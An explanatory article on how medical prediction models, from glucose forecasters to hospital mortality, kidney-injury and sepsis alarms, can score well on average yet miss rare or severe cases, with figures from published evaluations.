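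## Blood glucose forecasts and missed low-sugar episodes

Forecasting models have many examples of low blood glucose to train on, but few of record floods. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood, so patients inject insulin or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Too much can make glucose fall so low that it causes confusion, seizures, coma or death.

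Many patients wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, usually every five minutes. The target range is 70–180 mg/dL (3.9–10 mmol/L). Forecasting programs use the last few hours of readings, often with insulin doses and meals, to predict glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. If they predict a low, the patient can eat something sugary before it begins, or an automatic pump can reduce the insulin.

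*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested glucose forecasting programs on data from four clinical trials. It counted a low episode when three readings in a row fell below 70 mg/dL. Depending on the trial, the test patients averaged between three episodes a week and one a day. Episodes are rare among 288 readings a day, but each trial has thousands of them, so a simple lack of examples is unlikely to explain why the programs miss them.

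### When a forecast of 82 should set off an alarm

Suppose a program trained on squared error predicts 82 mg/dL half an hour from now, and that this is the true conditional mean. If the possible values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15, the chance of a value below 70 is

Φ((70 − 82) ÷ 15) = Φ(−0.8) ≈ 21%.

The forecast looks safe, and as a mean it is correct, yet the patient has a one-in-five chance of a low.

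Whether to sound an alarm depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of a low, and suppose a missed episode costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of 10p. Sounding the alarm costs 1 − p, if the patient can always prevent the low in time. The alarm is the better choice when

10p > 1 − p, so p > 1/11 ≈ 9%.

With a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, the chance of a low reaches 9% when the forecast is about 90 mg/dL. A program that sounds an alarm only when the forecast is below 70 gives no warning until a low is more likely than not, which makes sense only if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. Developers can therefore set the alarm level separately from the definition of a low, as *Towards a decision support system for post bariatric hypoglycaemia* does for people who have had weight-loss surgery.

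Moving the alarm level solves only part of the problem, because uncertainty varies between forecasts. A forecast of 90 implies a 2% chance of a low (below 70) if the standard deviation is 10, but a 21% chance if it is 25, perhaps because the patient has just taken insulin. A single number cannot distinguish these cases, even if it is a perfect conditional mean. Some programs also predict percentiles, including the network in *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*. If a missed low were judged ten times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm would sound whenever the 9th percentile fell below 70.

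### Clinical error grids

RMSE treats an error of 40 mg/dL the same at every glucose level. If the true value is 60 and the forecast is 100, the patient may do nothing about a dangerous low. If the true value is 260 and the forecast is 220, the patient would treat high glucose either way.

Error grids account for this difference. They plot the measured or predicted value against the true value. Their zones run from A for accurate values to E for the most dangerous errors, based on the treatment that a wrong value might prompt. Clarke and colleagues published a grid for home glucose meters in 1987, and Parkes and colleagues published another in 2000. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* explains that the newer surveillance error grid instead assigns a risk value to each prediction.

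A more elaborate version, continuous glucose-error grid analysis, adds a second grid for the rate of change. A forecast can be close to the true value and still mislead if it shows glucose rising when glucose is falling fast. The method combines both grids to label each forecast accurate, benign or erroneous, with "erroneous" meaning the error is dangerous.

### OhioT1DM and later benchmarks

For years, researchers compared their programs on OhioT1DM, a public dataset that first covered six people with type 1 diabetes for eight weeks. *GLYFE* (2020) tested nine methods on it, each trained separately for each patient. Repeating the last reading gave an RMSE of 28.3 mg/dL at 30 minutes, while several methods had RMSEs between 20 and 21. An LSTM, a type of network hydrologists use for rivers, had a lower RMSE than a plain feed-forward network but was worse at predicting low glucose.

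De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models*, compared an LSTM with support vector regression, an older machine-learning method. They also used IDIAB, their own dataset of six people with type 2 diabetes. The last column counts only forecasts for times when glucose was actually low:

| Dataset | Method | RMSE at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | Dangerous errors at low glucose |
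|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Support vector regression | 20.2 | 45% |
| OhioT1DM | LSTM | 20.5 | 58% |
| IDIAB | Support vector regression | 20.3 | 30% |
| IDIAB | LSTM | 19.9 | 59% |

On IDIAB, the LSTM had the lower RMSE but nearly twice the rate of dangerous errors at low glucose. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because there were only six patients and the spread between them was more than 30 percentage points. The OhioT1DM results do show how an overall figure can hide dangerous errors at low glucose, even when it comes from an error grid. Only 5% of the LSTM's OhioT1DM forecasts were dangerous across all glucose levels.

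*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses data from pump users with meal records, selected from 13 public datasets covering 1,895 people. The crudest method, linear extrapolation, extends the trend of the last 15 minutes in a straight line. It had the worst RMSE at 30 minutes, 30.6 mg/dL, against 19.95 for the best network. It also put 2.6% of its forecasts in the three most dangerous zones of an error grid, compared with 0.5% for the network. Yet in the lowest glucose range, linear extrapolation had the smallest errors of any method for forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead.

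Jeffries and colleagues suggest that the trained models may generalise poorly at low glucose. But they sorted the errors by the glucose level that occurred, which creates the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose glucose is at 100 mg/dL and has been falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. Linear extrapolation predicts 70 in half an hour, while a network that has learned that many such falls level off might predict 80. The linear forecast is closer if glucose drops to 65, and the network's is closer if it levels off at 90, but only the first case counts towards the low-glucose score. The result therefore cannot show which method would give better warnings.

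Two "foundation" models, which developers train on large collections of data for use on many tasks or patients, were among the methods that lost to linear extrapolation in that range. CGM-LSM, a foundation model trained on almost 16 million glucose records, has a reported one-hour RMSE of about 15.9 on OhioT1DM, while the best methods in *GLYFE* scored about 32. *GlucoAgent* (2026), which compares CGM-LSM with another benchmark, explains why such figures can measure different things. CGM-LSM's score is the average of the RMSEs of individual forecasts, each calculated over all the forecast's steps. It therefore includes the first minutes, which are easier to predict, and gives rare large errors less influence than an overall RMSE would.

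General-purpose models not trained on glucose data do not consistently beat a good linear regression, according to *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting* (2026). A low RMSE may also partly reflect who took part, since *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction* found lower errors in people whose glucose was better controlled.

### Warnings at a fixed number of false alarms

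Namazi and Shakeri avoided the forecaster's dilemma by counting false alarms. Their alarm sounded when any forecast value in the next hour fell below a threshold, then stayed silent for at least an hour. For each model and trial, they chose the threshold using a separate group of patients, aiming for at most two false alarms per patient per day, and kept it fixed for the test. They counted an episode as caught if the alarm sounded at least 15 minutes before it began.

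The table compares a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), DLinear (a linear model that doesn't account for insulin), and a baseline that repeats the last reading.

| Trial (ages) | Test patients | 60-minute RMSE: GRU / DLinear / baseline | Episodes caught: GRU / DLinear / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 (14–71) | 24 | 22.3 / 23.1 / 27.9 | 88.6% / 91.6% / 74.6% |
| IOBP2 (6–79) | 67 | 24.1 / 26.4 / 31.2 | 79.3% / 85.5% / 66.5% |
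| DCLP5 (6–13) | 20 | 30.7 / 35.0 / 37.9 | 55.1% / 52.5% / 42.5% |
| PEDAP (2–5) | 21 | 29.5 / 34.3 / 37.7 | 49.5% / 39.6% / 30.0% |

In IOBP2, DLinear's RMSE was about 10% higher than the GRU's, but DLinear caught more low-glucose episodes with the same number of false alarms, 2.22 a day. The confidence intervals for the share of episodes caught do not overlap. The GRU was better on average but worse at low glucose, and neither selective scoring nor a badly chosen alarm level explains this. In PEDAP, the GRU was clearly better on both measures. The differences in the other two trials were small enough to be due to chance.

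All seven trained forecasters with a reported RMSE beat the baseline on both measures in all four trials, so a lower average error does not generally make warnings worse. But among these seven, RMSE poorly predicted which would give the best warnings. It is unclear why DLinear did so well in IOBP2.

The ranking also depends on how much warning a patient needs. In PEDAP, the GRU caught 91% of episodes at least five minutes ahead, slightly fewer than the baseline. It caught only half at least 15 minutes ahead, but that was far more than the baseline caught. Five minutes of warning may be too little, because food takes time to raise glucose and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

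Warnings were less reliable soon after a bolus, a larger insulin dose that patients take for a meal or to correct high glucose. The alarms caught 49.5% of episodes that began within 30 minutes of a bolus and 67.6% of the others, averaged over eight trained forecasters and the four trials. The baseline was also worse after a bolus, so these episodes are probably harder for any method to predict.

### Training on the cost of an error

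Developers can change the error that the network is trained to minimize instead of adjusting the alarm. In 2012 Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli proposed a glucose-specific squared error, which multiplies each squared error by a penalty that is larger when glucose is dangerously low or high. De Bois and colleagues report that this reduced dangerous predictions but also lowered average accuracy somewhat, and that it was tested only with simple models and virtual patients.

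The earlier example shows how such a penalty works. Suppose training gives outcomes below 70 ten times the weight of the rest. The possible values below 70 average 61.5, and those above average 87.5. The best forecast is now the weighted mean,

(10 × 0.21 × 61.5 + 0.79 × 87.5) ÷ (10 × 0.21 + 0.79) ≈ 69 mg/dL.

The forecast drops from 82 to just below the threshold, and its expected RMSE rises from 15 to about 20. The weighting favors exaggerated forecasts, as does scoring only the extreme cases, but here the developers intend the exaggeration.

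De Bois and colleagues tried this approach on real patients. They gave a tenfold weight to errors in the dangerous zones at low glucose and added a penalty for predicting the wrong rate of change. These are the OhioT1DM results at 30 minutes:

| Training objective for the LSTM | RMSE (mg/dL) | Dangerous errors, all forecasts | Dangerous errors at low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 20.5 | 5.1% | 58% |
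| Squared error and rate of change | 21.5 | 4.1% | 71% |
| Clinical weights | 21.7 | 3.5% | 42% |
| Clinical weights, less emphasis on accuracy | 23.5 | 3.1% | 36% |
| Clinical weights, no reward for accuracy within safe zones | 47.7 | 2.4% | 8% |

The clinical weights raised RMSE by 6% and cut dangerous errors at low glucose by about a quarter. Reducing dangerous errors further made the forecasts much less accurate on average. The version with 36% dangerous errors, which also smoothed its forecasts, had about the same average absolute error as repeating the last reading, and the version with 8% had more than twice that error. Penalising only the rate of change reduced dangerous errors overall but increased them at low glucose, where they matter most.

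Support vector regression, without any clinical weights, had a 45% rate of dangerous errors at low glucose and a lower RMSE than any of these LSTMs. Changing the method therefore achieved most of the reduction in dangerous errors that the first set of weights did. De Bois and colleagues also did not count false low-glucose alarms, so part of the gain may come simply from predicting lower glucose values.

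Namazi and Shakeri provide a better test of that possibility. They trained the same network, PatchMLP, with its usual loss and with Glimmer, which gives more weight to errors outside the normal range. With almost the same number of false alarms, the Glimmer version caught more episodes in all four trials. In three of them the gain was between one and three percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, but in PEDAP the share of episodes caught rose from 38.9% to 48.2%. RMSE rose in two trials, by up to 8%, and fell slightly in the other two. Clinical weighting can therefore make a forecast more informative as well as lower its values.

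### Forecasts that reverse the effect of insulin

A model with low average error can also be wrong about whether more insulin raises or lowers glucose, which matters when a program helps to choose insulin doses. Namazi and Shakeri used a simulator of adults with type 1 diabetes to run the same episodes with the same meals but different amounts of insulin. More background insulin, which a pump delivers continuously, lowered glucose. Five neural networks and a linear model predicted the correct direction of this effect four hours later in only 5–10% of cases.

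The likely reason is that the simulated patients' automatic pumps gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising, so more insulin in the training data went with higher glucose later (a correlation of 0.45). When the researchers changed the insulin themselves, the correlation was −0.93. A network can use the misleading pattern to predict the recorded data well, because the same pump controls the insulin there, but it fails to predict what would happen with a different dose.

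The models were better at predicting the effect of an extra bolus, but they were not good at choosing one. The linear model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 86% of cases but picked the dose with the lowest simulated risk in only 6% of episodes. The comparison counted simulated risk for only four hours, so it may have favoured large doses whose effects lasted longer. Still, a program that predicts that more insulin will raise glucose could recommend extra insulin to a patient who is already heading for a low, and more records from the same kind of pump would not necessarily correct the error.

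## Hospital models that predict death and deterioration

Models can learn misleading patterns from hospital records, as the glucose networks did from insulin-pump records. Hospital records show outcomes for patients under treatment, so a dangerous sign that doctors treat well may look harmless. Some models trained on these records predict a lower risk of death when vital signs become critically abnormal.

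### From measurements to a warning

Nurses on an ordinary ward regularly measure heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen level. A traditional early warning score gives points for each value outside a set range and adds them up. In *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021) point out that these scores don't account for whether a patient is improving or getting worse, and that they count each measurement separately, although a fast heartbeat can mean something different in a patient with a fever.

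Machine-learning models can account for trends and combinations of measurements. eCART, a model used in US hospitals, combines age and other personal details with vital signs and laboratory results to predict cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, applied it to 919,319 past hospital stays and found that about 10% passed its alert threshold at least once. Reviewers read the records of 3,995 of the flagged stays and judged that 62% involved real deterioration. The rest were false alarms, such as a jump in heart rate when a patient got out of bed. Because the reviewers read only flagged records, they could not tell how many deteriorating patients eCART missed.

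Serious events are rare on hospital wards. In one study that Muralitharan and colleagues reviewed, 35,585 admissions led to 1,789 deaths, 1,161 unplanned transfers to intensive care and 199 cardiac arrests. Researchers often combine such outcomes, which gives a model more events to learn from. Cardiac arrests made up only 6% of the combined total in this study, so a model could miss them all and still predict 94% of the events.

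The rules for selecting patients can make the sickest even rarer in a study's data. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict this sudden loss of kidney function on patients from two South Korean hospitals and from MIMIC-IV, a database of US intensive care records. They included patients with the injury only if their records covered at least 72 hours before it began, which excluded many who developed it soon after reaching intensive care. Only 4.9% of the remaining intensive care patients had the injury, although it normally affects more than half.

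### Patients constructed to be critically ill

An ordinary test set contains few patients with extreme values, so a model can score well without being tested on certain emergencies. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) therefore created their own test patients for *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*.

The first models predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care records, using 17 measurements per patient. The main dataset, MIMIC-III, contained 21,139 stays, of which 13.2% ended in death. Most tests compared a logistic regression, an LSTM and a "channel-wise" LSTM, which processes each measurement separately before combining them. A predicted risk above about 22% counted as an alert.

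The researchers then copied the records of five real patients who had survived with healthy values throughout. In some copies, they replaced one measurement with a value from the range found in the data, held it near that level for all 48 hours and left everything else unchanged. One such copy might describe a patient who breathes far too slowly but is otherwise well. Other copies had two or six abnormal measurements. If the altered values stayed within a range described as critical in the medical literature, the researchers labelled the record as a death.

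They made 12 more records by *gradient ascent*. A computer calculates how a small change in each input would alter the LSTM's error, shifts a healthy record slightly in the direction that raises the error most, and repeats. The resulting records show patients getting worse over the 48 hours, for example with steadily falling blood pressure. Altogether, they constructed 177,507 records.

| Constructed records | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
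|---|---|---|---|
| One critical measurement | 37.7% flagged | 37.8% flagged | 22.4% flagged |
| Several critical measurements | 6.2% flagged | 45.7% flagged | 69.3% flagged |
| Worsening over 48 hours | 4 of 12 flagged | 8 of 12 flagged | 4 of 12 flagged |

Pias and colleagues summarise the mortality results by saying that the models failed to recognise 66% of "injuries". Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reported that the models missed 66% of injuries that could lead to a patient's death in hospital. The figure is a share of constructed records, so it doesn't mean the models would miss two thirds of dying patients.

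### Why a model may flag only one extreme

The logistic regression did so badly on several critical measurements partly because of its design. It reduced each measurement to summary figures such as the mean, minimum and maximum, then multiplied each by a weight. If a vital sign stays at a steady value x, its mean, minimum and maximum are all close to x, so together they contribute about

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × x

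to the risk score. As x rises, this contribution can only rise or only fall. But many vital signs are dangerous at both ends. A model that gives a higher risk to patients who breathe very fast must therefore give a lower risk to those who breathe very slowly.

When the researchers set six vital signs to critically high values, the logistic regression gave every altered record a lower risk than the healthy patient's record it was based on. Training on more patients would not fix this, because whatever its weights, the model can only move risk in one direction as a vital sign rises. Separate inputs for "too low" and "too high" would fix it, and traditional early warning scores already award points this way.

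The neural networks had no such restriction. The LSTM learned that both very low and very high systolic blood pressure are dangerous, but it missed the danger of very slow breathing, low oxygen and abnormal glucose. Most values in the training data were close to normal. The software added to this imbalance by replacing each missing measurement with the patient's latest value or, if there was none, with a normal one.

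The networks also gave inconsistent results for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15 by adding scores for eye opening, speech and movement. A lower score is always worse, but the channel-wise LSTM predicted a 58% risk of death for a record with a score of 12, 1% for one with a score of 10, and almost zero for one with a score of 8, which counts as a severe injury. The logistic regression handled the scale better than either network because a straight line is enough to model this relationship.

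### Are the constructed patients realistic?

Real illness rarely changes only one vital sign. Someone who breathed far too slowly for two days would probably also have abnormal oxygen levels. The Glasgow test included every possible combination of scores, even that of a patient who opens his eyes and speaks clearly but cannot move at all. This can happen after a spinal injury, but people don't usually lose consciousness this way.

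Pias and colleagues measured how unusual their patients were with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far values would have to move, on average, to turn one dataset into another. Records with several critical measurements were at a distance of 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set. The researchers accept that this distance partly explains the poor results, but argue that a hospital could encounter such patients.

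The labels are a bigger problem. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 records, and the researchers inferred the labels for the rest from ranges in the medical literature. A critical value does not make death likely if treatment works. For instance, a nurse can correct low blood glucose within minutes, so a model might be right to predict that most such patients will leave hospital alive. That prediction would still be a poor guide to who needs help now.

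Because all the critical records counted as deaths, the percentages in the table measure only sensitivity, not false alarms. A fairer test would compare the predicted risk with the share of real patients with similar values who died. The drop in predicted risk when six vital signs became critical is more convincing evidence of a fault, because it does not depend on the true risk being above 22%.

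### The same test for cancer

Pias and colleagues also tested models that predict whether cancer patients will survive five years. For breast cancer, they trained a neural network on 248,751 patients from a US registry, 12.7% of whom had died. The network classified 48.9% of the constructed cases correctly. They contrast this with the 90% accuracy that earlier work widely reported for patients who died.

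Much of this gap could come from the test. The researchers labelled cases with a tumour grade of 2 to 4 as deaths (a higher grade means the cancer cells grow and spread faster). Yet of the 3,002 patients in the registry with grade 4 tumours, 2,362 (79%) survived. When the researchers changed the grade of 21,723 survivors to 4 and left their other details alone, the network flagged 6.7%. The researchers counted the other 93.3% as failures, although most of those predictions of survival may well have been right.

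The researchers made the same change to the data of 3,152 patients who had died, and the network flagged 63.9% of them, so it could distinguish many of them from survivors by their other details. This also suggests that its ordinary sensitivity was closer to 60% than 90%, so the constructed cases probably lowered its performance by less than the comparison implies.

The network raised no alert for tumour size alone, even at 986 mm (nearly a metre), the test's upper limit, which was taken from the registry. It did flag at least 90% of cases that combined a large tumour, extensive spread to the lymph nodes and the highest grade. That combination was extreme, but all three signs indicated higher risk.

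### What the remedies achieved

Pias and colleagues tried three common ways of compensating for the small number of deaths. SMOTE creates artificial patients whose measurements fall between those of real patients. If two patients who died had breathing rates of 30 and 34 a minute, an artificial one might have a rate of 32. AdaSyn works similarly but concentrates on cases that are hard to classify. Reweighting makes errors on the existing deaths count for more, without adding patients.

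None of these methods consistently helped. AdaSyn improved the LSTM's response to high blood pressure but did poorly in other tests, and models trained with SMOTE still predicted low risks for patients with critically high vital signs. Both methods create synthetic patients by interpolating between existing ones, so they add no examples with more extreme values.

Replacing the LSTM with a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, helped more. The transformer responded more strongly to fast breathing and low temperature, but it still missed very slow breathing and very high temperature.

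The researchers think medical knowledge has to come from outside the patient data. They suggest using simple rules to catch obvious emergencies before a model assesses the remaining patients, software to detect patients unlike those in the training data, or a medical language model to do the first check. They did not test any of these ideas. Rules would fix the blind spot for slow breathing, but each added rule could also cause false alarms.

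### Severe kidney injury was easier to detect

In 2019 Google's AI company DeepMind presented a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained it on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* (2021) reports that the model predicted 55.8% of all episodes in hospital but 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, in which a machine filters the patient's blood. At these detection rates, it raised two false alerts for every true one.

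Patients who needed dialysis were rarer and more seriously ill, yet the model missed a smaller share of them, probably because severe kidney injury causes larger changes in the blood tests it uses. Mild injury may cause only a small rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and such a rise is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

A case is rare if the training data contain few like it, and severe if the patient faces serious harm. A severe case can be easy to detect if it continues a pattern that the model has learned from milder ones. If higher creatinine has always meant more danger, a very high value should raise the predicted risk further, even if few patients have had one. But a model trained mostly on patients with fast breathing may predict less risk as the breathing rate falls, even when the patient is breathing very slowly and is in danger.

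Models can also miss a severe outcome because the inputs don't clearly show it. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026) tested three kinds of network on patients who had received blood stem cells from a donor. When the researchers used the highest of five predictions for each patient, all three kinds caught more than 90% of deaths, with about three false alerts for every true one. But every network missed one patient, whose predicted risk never passed 18%. The patient's decline did not show clearly in the laboratory values, so a different alarm score would not have provided the missing information.

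Detecting a severe case is also less useful if the alert comes late. In *Can we predict the future of respiratory failure prediction?* (2025), Pearce, Nemati and colleagues argue that tools based on fast breathing and low oxygen probably identify lung failure that has already begun or is about to begin. Most experts on their panel wanted 12 to 24 hours' warning, which would leave time for tests and preventive treatment.

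### Patients hidden by the average

DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on data from veterans, about 94% of whom were men. Researchers at the University of Michigan later rebuilt it and tested it on veterans and on patients at their own hospital. In the headline of *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the university added that it does so only with "some tweaking". In the study, Cao and colleagues (2022) found that the model performed worse for women in both groups. For the more severe stages of injury, it ranked women by risk less accurately.

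Further training on data from the Michigan hospital, which had more even numbers of men and women, largely removed the difference there, but the difference remained among veterans. The shortage of women in the original data therefore cannot fully explain it.

The Michigan researchers could check this because hospital records state a patient's sex, but often nobody has recorded the characteristic that matters. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the name *hidden stratification* for cases where a good average conceals failure in an unlabelled subgroup. One of their examples is a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" showed patients who already had a chest tube to treat it. The network did much worse on patients without a tube, who were still waiting for treatment.

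Lee and colleagues' kidney data show how small such a group can be. At Ilsan Hospital, where they developed their networks, 9,485 admissions involved kidney injury, but only 39 reached stage 3, the most severe. A model could miss all 39 and lose just 0.4 percentage points of sensitivity. The hospital's test set contained a tenth of the admissions, so it probably included about four stage 3 patients. One of the networks achieved an overall AUROC of 0.96 there, but that is almost no evidence of how well it predicted stage 3 injury.

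### From one prediction to continuous monitoring

That network, a masked CNN, had the highest AUROC of the five models that Lee and colleagues compared at Ilsan. On 68,615 admissions to the second Korean hospital, its AUROC fell to 0.82, while a transformer's fell only from 0.92 at Ilsan to 0.91. On the US intensive care patients, the two models were almost equal at 0.96.

These scores are for models trained to identify kidney injury as it begins. Versions trained to predict it 72 hours ahead, which would give doctors the most time to act, had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.71 on the US patients.

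Lee and colleagues also simulated continuous monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours over the three days before the injury. The transformer's AUROC on the US patients rose from 0.73 three days before the injury to 0.98 at its onset. This is useful for an alarm, but much of the model's accuracy comes when the injury is already developing.

With the alert threshold at 0.5, the transformer caught 72–99.6% of patients with kidney injury, depending on the hospital, and raised false alerts for 7–8% of the others. Staff would have had to check about two flagged patients to find each real case. The masked CNN raised false alerts for more than 98% of patients without kidney injury. The threshold may explain part of that difference. In the ordinary test, the researchers had used a higher threshold of 0.62 for this network, and it had raised false alerts for only 7% of uninjured patients at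 Ilsan.

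## Sepsis and low-blood-pressure alarms whose test results misled

Some hospital alarms recalculate a patient's risk every few minutes, so researchers testing them must choose which patients and predictions to count. That choice greatly changed how well two commercial alarms appeared to work, one for sepsis and one for low blood pressure during surgery.

### The Epic Sepsis Model outside its developer's data

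Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that turns a patient's electronic record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital set alerts to sound at a score of 6.

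Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of only 0.63 among 27,697 Michigan patients. Their counts give this table of hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

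The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors gave most of the 843 correctly flagged patients timely antibiotics. The other 183, whom an alert might have helped, made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

The two sets of figures are based on different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to doctors, though he did not call its analysis wrong. Jercich's *Research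 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

The Epic model's average skill was weak outside its development setting, so it is not an example of a model that does well on average but fails in rare cases.

### Predictions made after doctors suspect sepsis

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The patient receives antibiotics at 10:30. The prediction model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score jumps from 4 to 9 at 10:45. At 14:00 a laboratory result shows organ damage, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. If evaluators count every prediction before 14:00, they credit the model with more than three hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected an infection before the score rose.

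In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much such predictions contribute. They analyzed 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and took the model's highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time. They counted orders for blood cultures, antibiotics, intravenous fluids or a lactate blood test, which can reveal poor oxygen supply to the tissues, as signs that clinicians had begun to act.

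| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the model's positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert gave almost no information about the patient's risk.

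Blood cultures made the most difference of the four orders. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the culture order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, whereas counting only those made before the fluid order lowered it to 0.61. Doctors usually order a culture because they already suspect a serious infection, so patients with an order are much more likely to have sepsis. The order also leads to treatment and further tests, which give the model more data. Finally, one of the two official definitions that Kamran and colleagues combined requires a blood culture and antibiotics, so ordering them helps determine who counts as a sepsis case.

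In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. A test that uses only predictions made before that point therefore still includes many made after clinicians had begun to act.

The stricter cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders recorded by the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the effect of earlier timing from that of the model's reliance on clinicians' actions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, personal details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough comparison, earlier timing explains more than half of the Epic model's drop, and reliance on clinicians'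 actions could explain the rest.

The evaluation method may also have put both models at a disadvantage. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, long enough for about 15 scores, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, long enough for about 258. If each score had an independent 0.5% chance of reaching the alert level by accident, 7% of patients would have a false alert after 15 scores and 73% after 258. Scores from one patient are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it could help to explain an AUROC below 0.5. An alarm that runs throughout a long stay also has more chances to go off wrongly in practice, so the effect is not simply a flaw in the test.

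According to Becker's, Epic responded that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence of benefits for patients. An alarm might help even if it repeats what one doctor already suspects, for example by prompting a colleague to act sooner. But that benefit would come from the workflow and would not show that the model could predict sepsis before clinicians recognised it.

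### The revised sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees. Each hospital system can train it on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They used the Sepsis-3 research definition, which requires organ dysfunction and suspected infection. They then repeated the test using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. To compare the sites, they set each alarm threshold to catch 60% of cases.

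| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model had a higher AUROC than the original at all four sites and kept nearly all of its skill when the researchers removed predictions made after clinicians had acted. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the original problem, but false alarms remained common, with three to seven for every correct alert.

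The excluded patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that situation. Counting these patients as missed would lower the model's sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Nobody can expect much warning for a patient who arrives with sepsis, but a hospital that reads "60%" may not realise the figure excludes these patients.

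*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies judge a model by each patient's highest score. An alert then counts as correct even if sepsis begins days later. When Wong and colleagues instead checked every score separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2–4% of the high scores.

The mix of patients matters too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing its scores to clinicians. The alerts therefore could not influence which patients got cultures and antibiotics, and so who counted as having sepsis. The results under Sepsis-3 were:

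| Patients | Visits | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |

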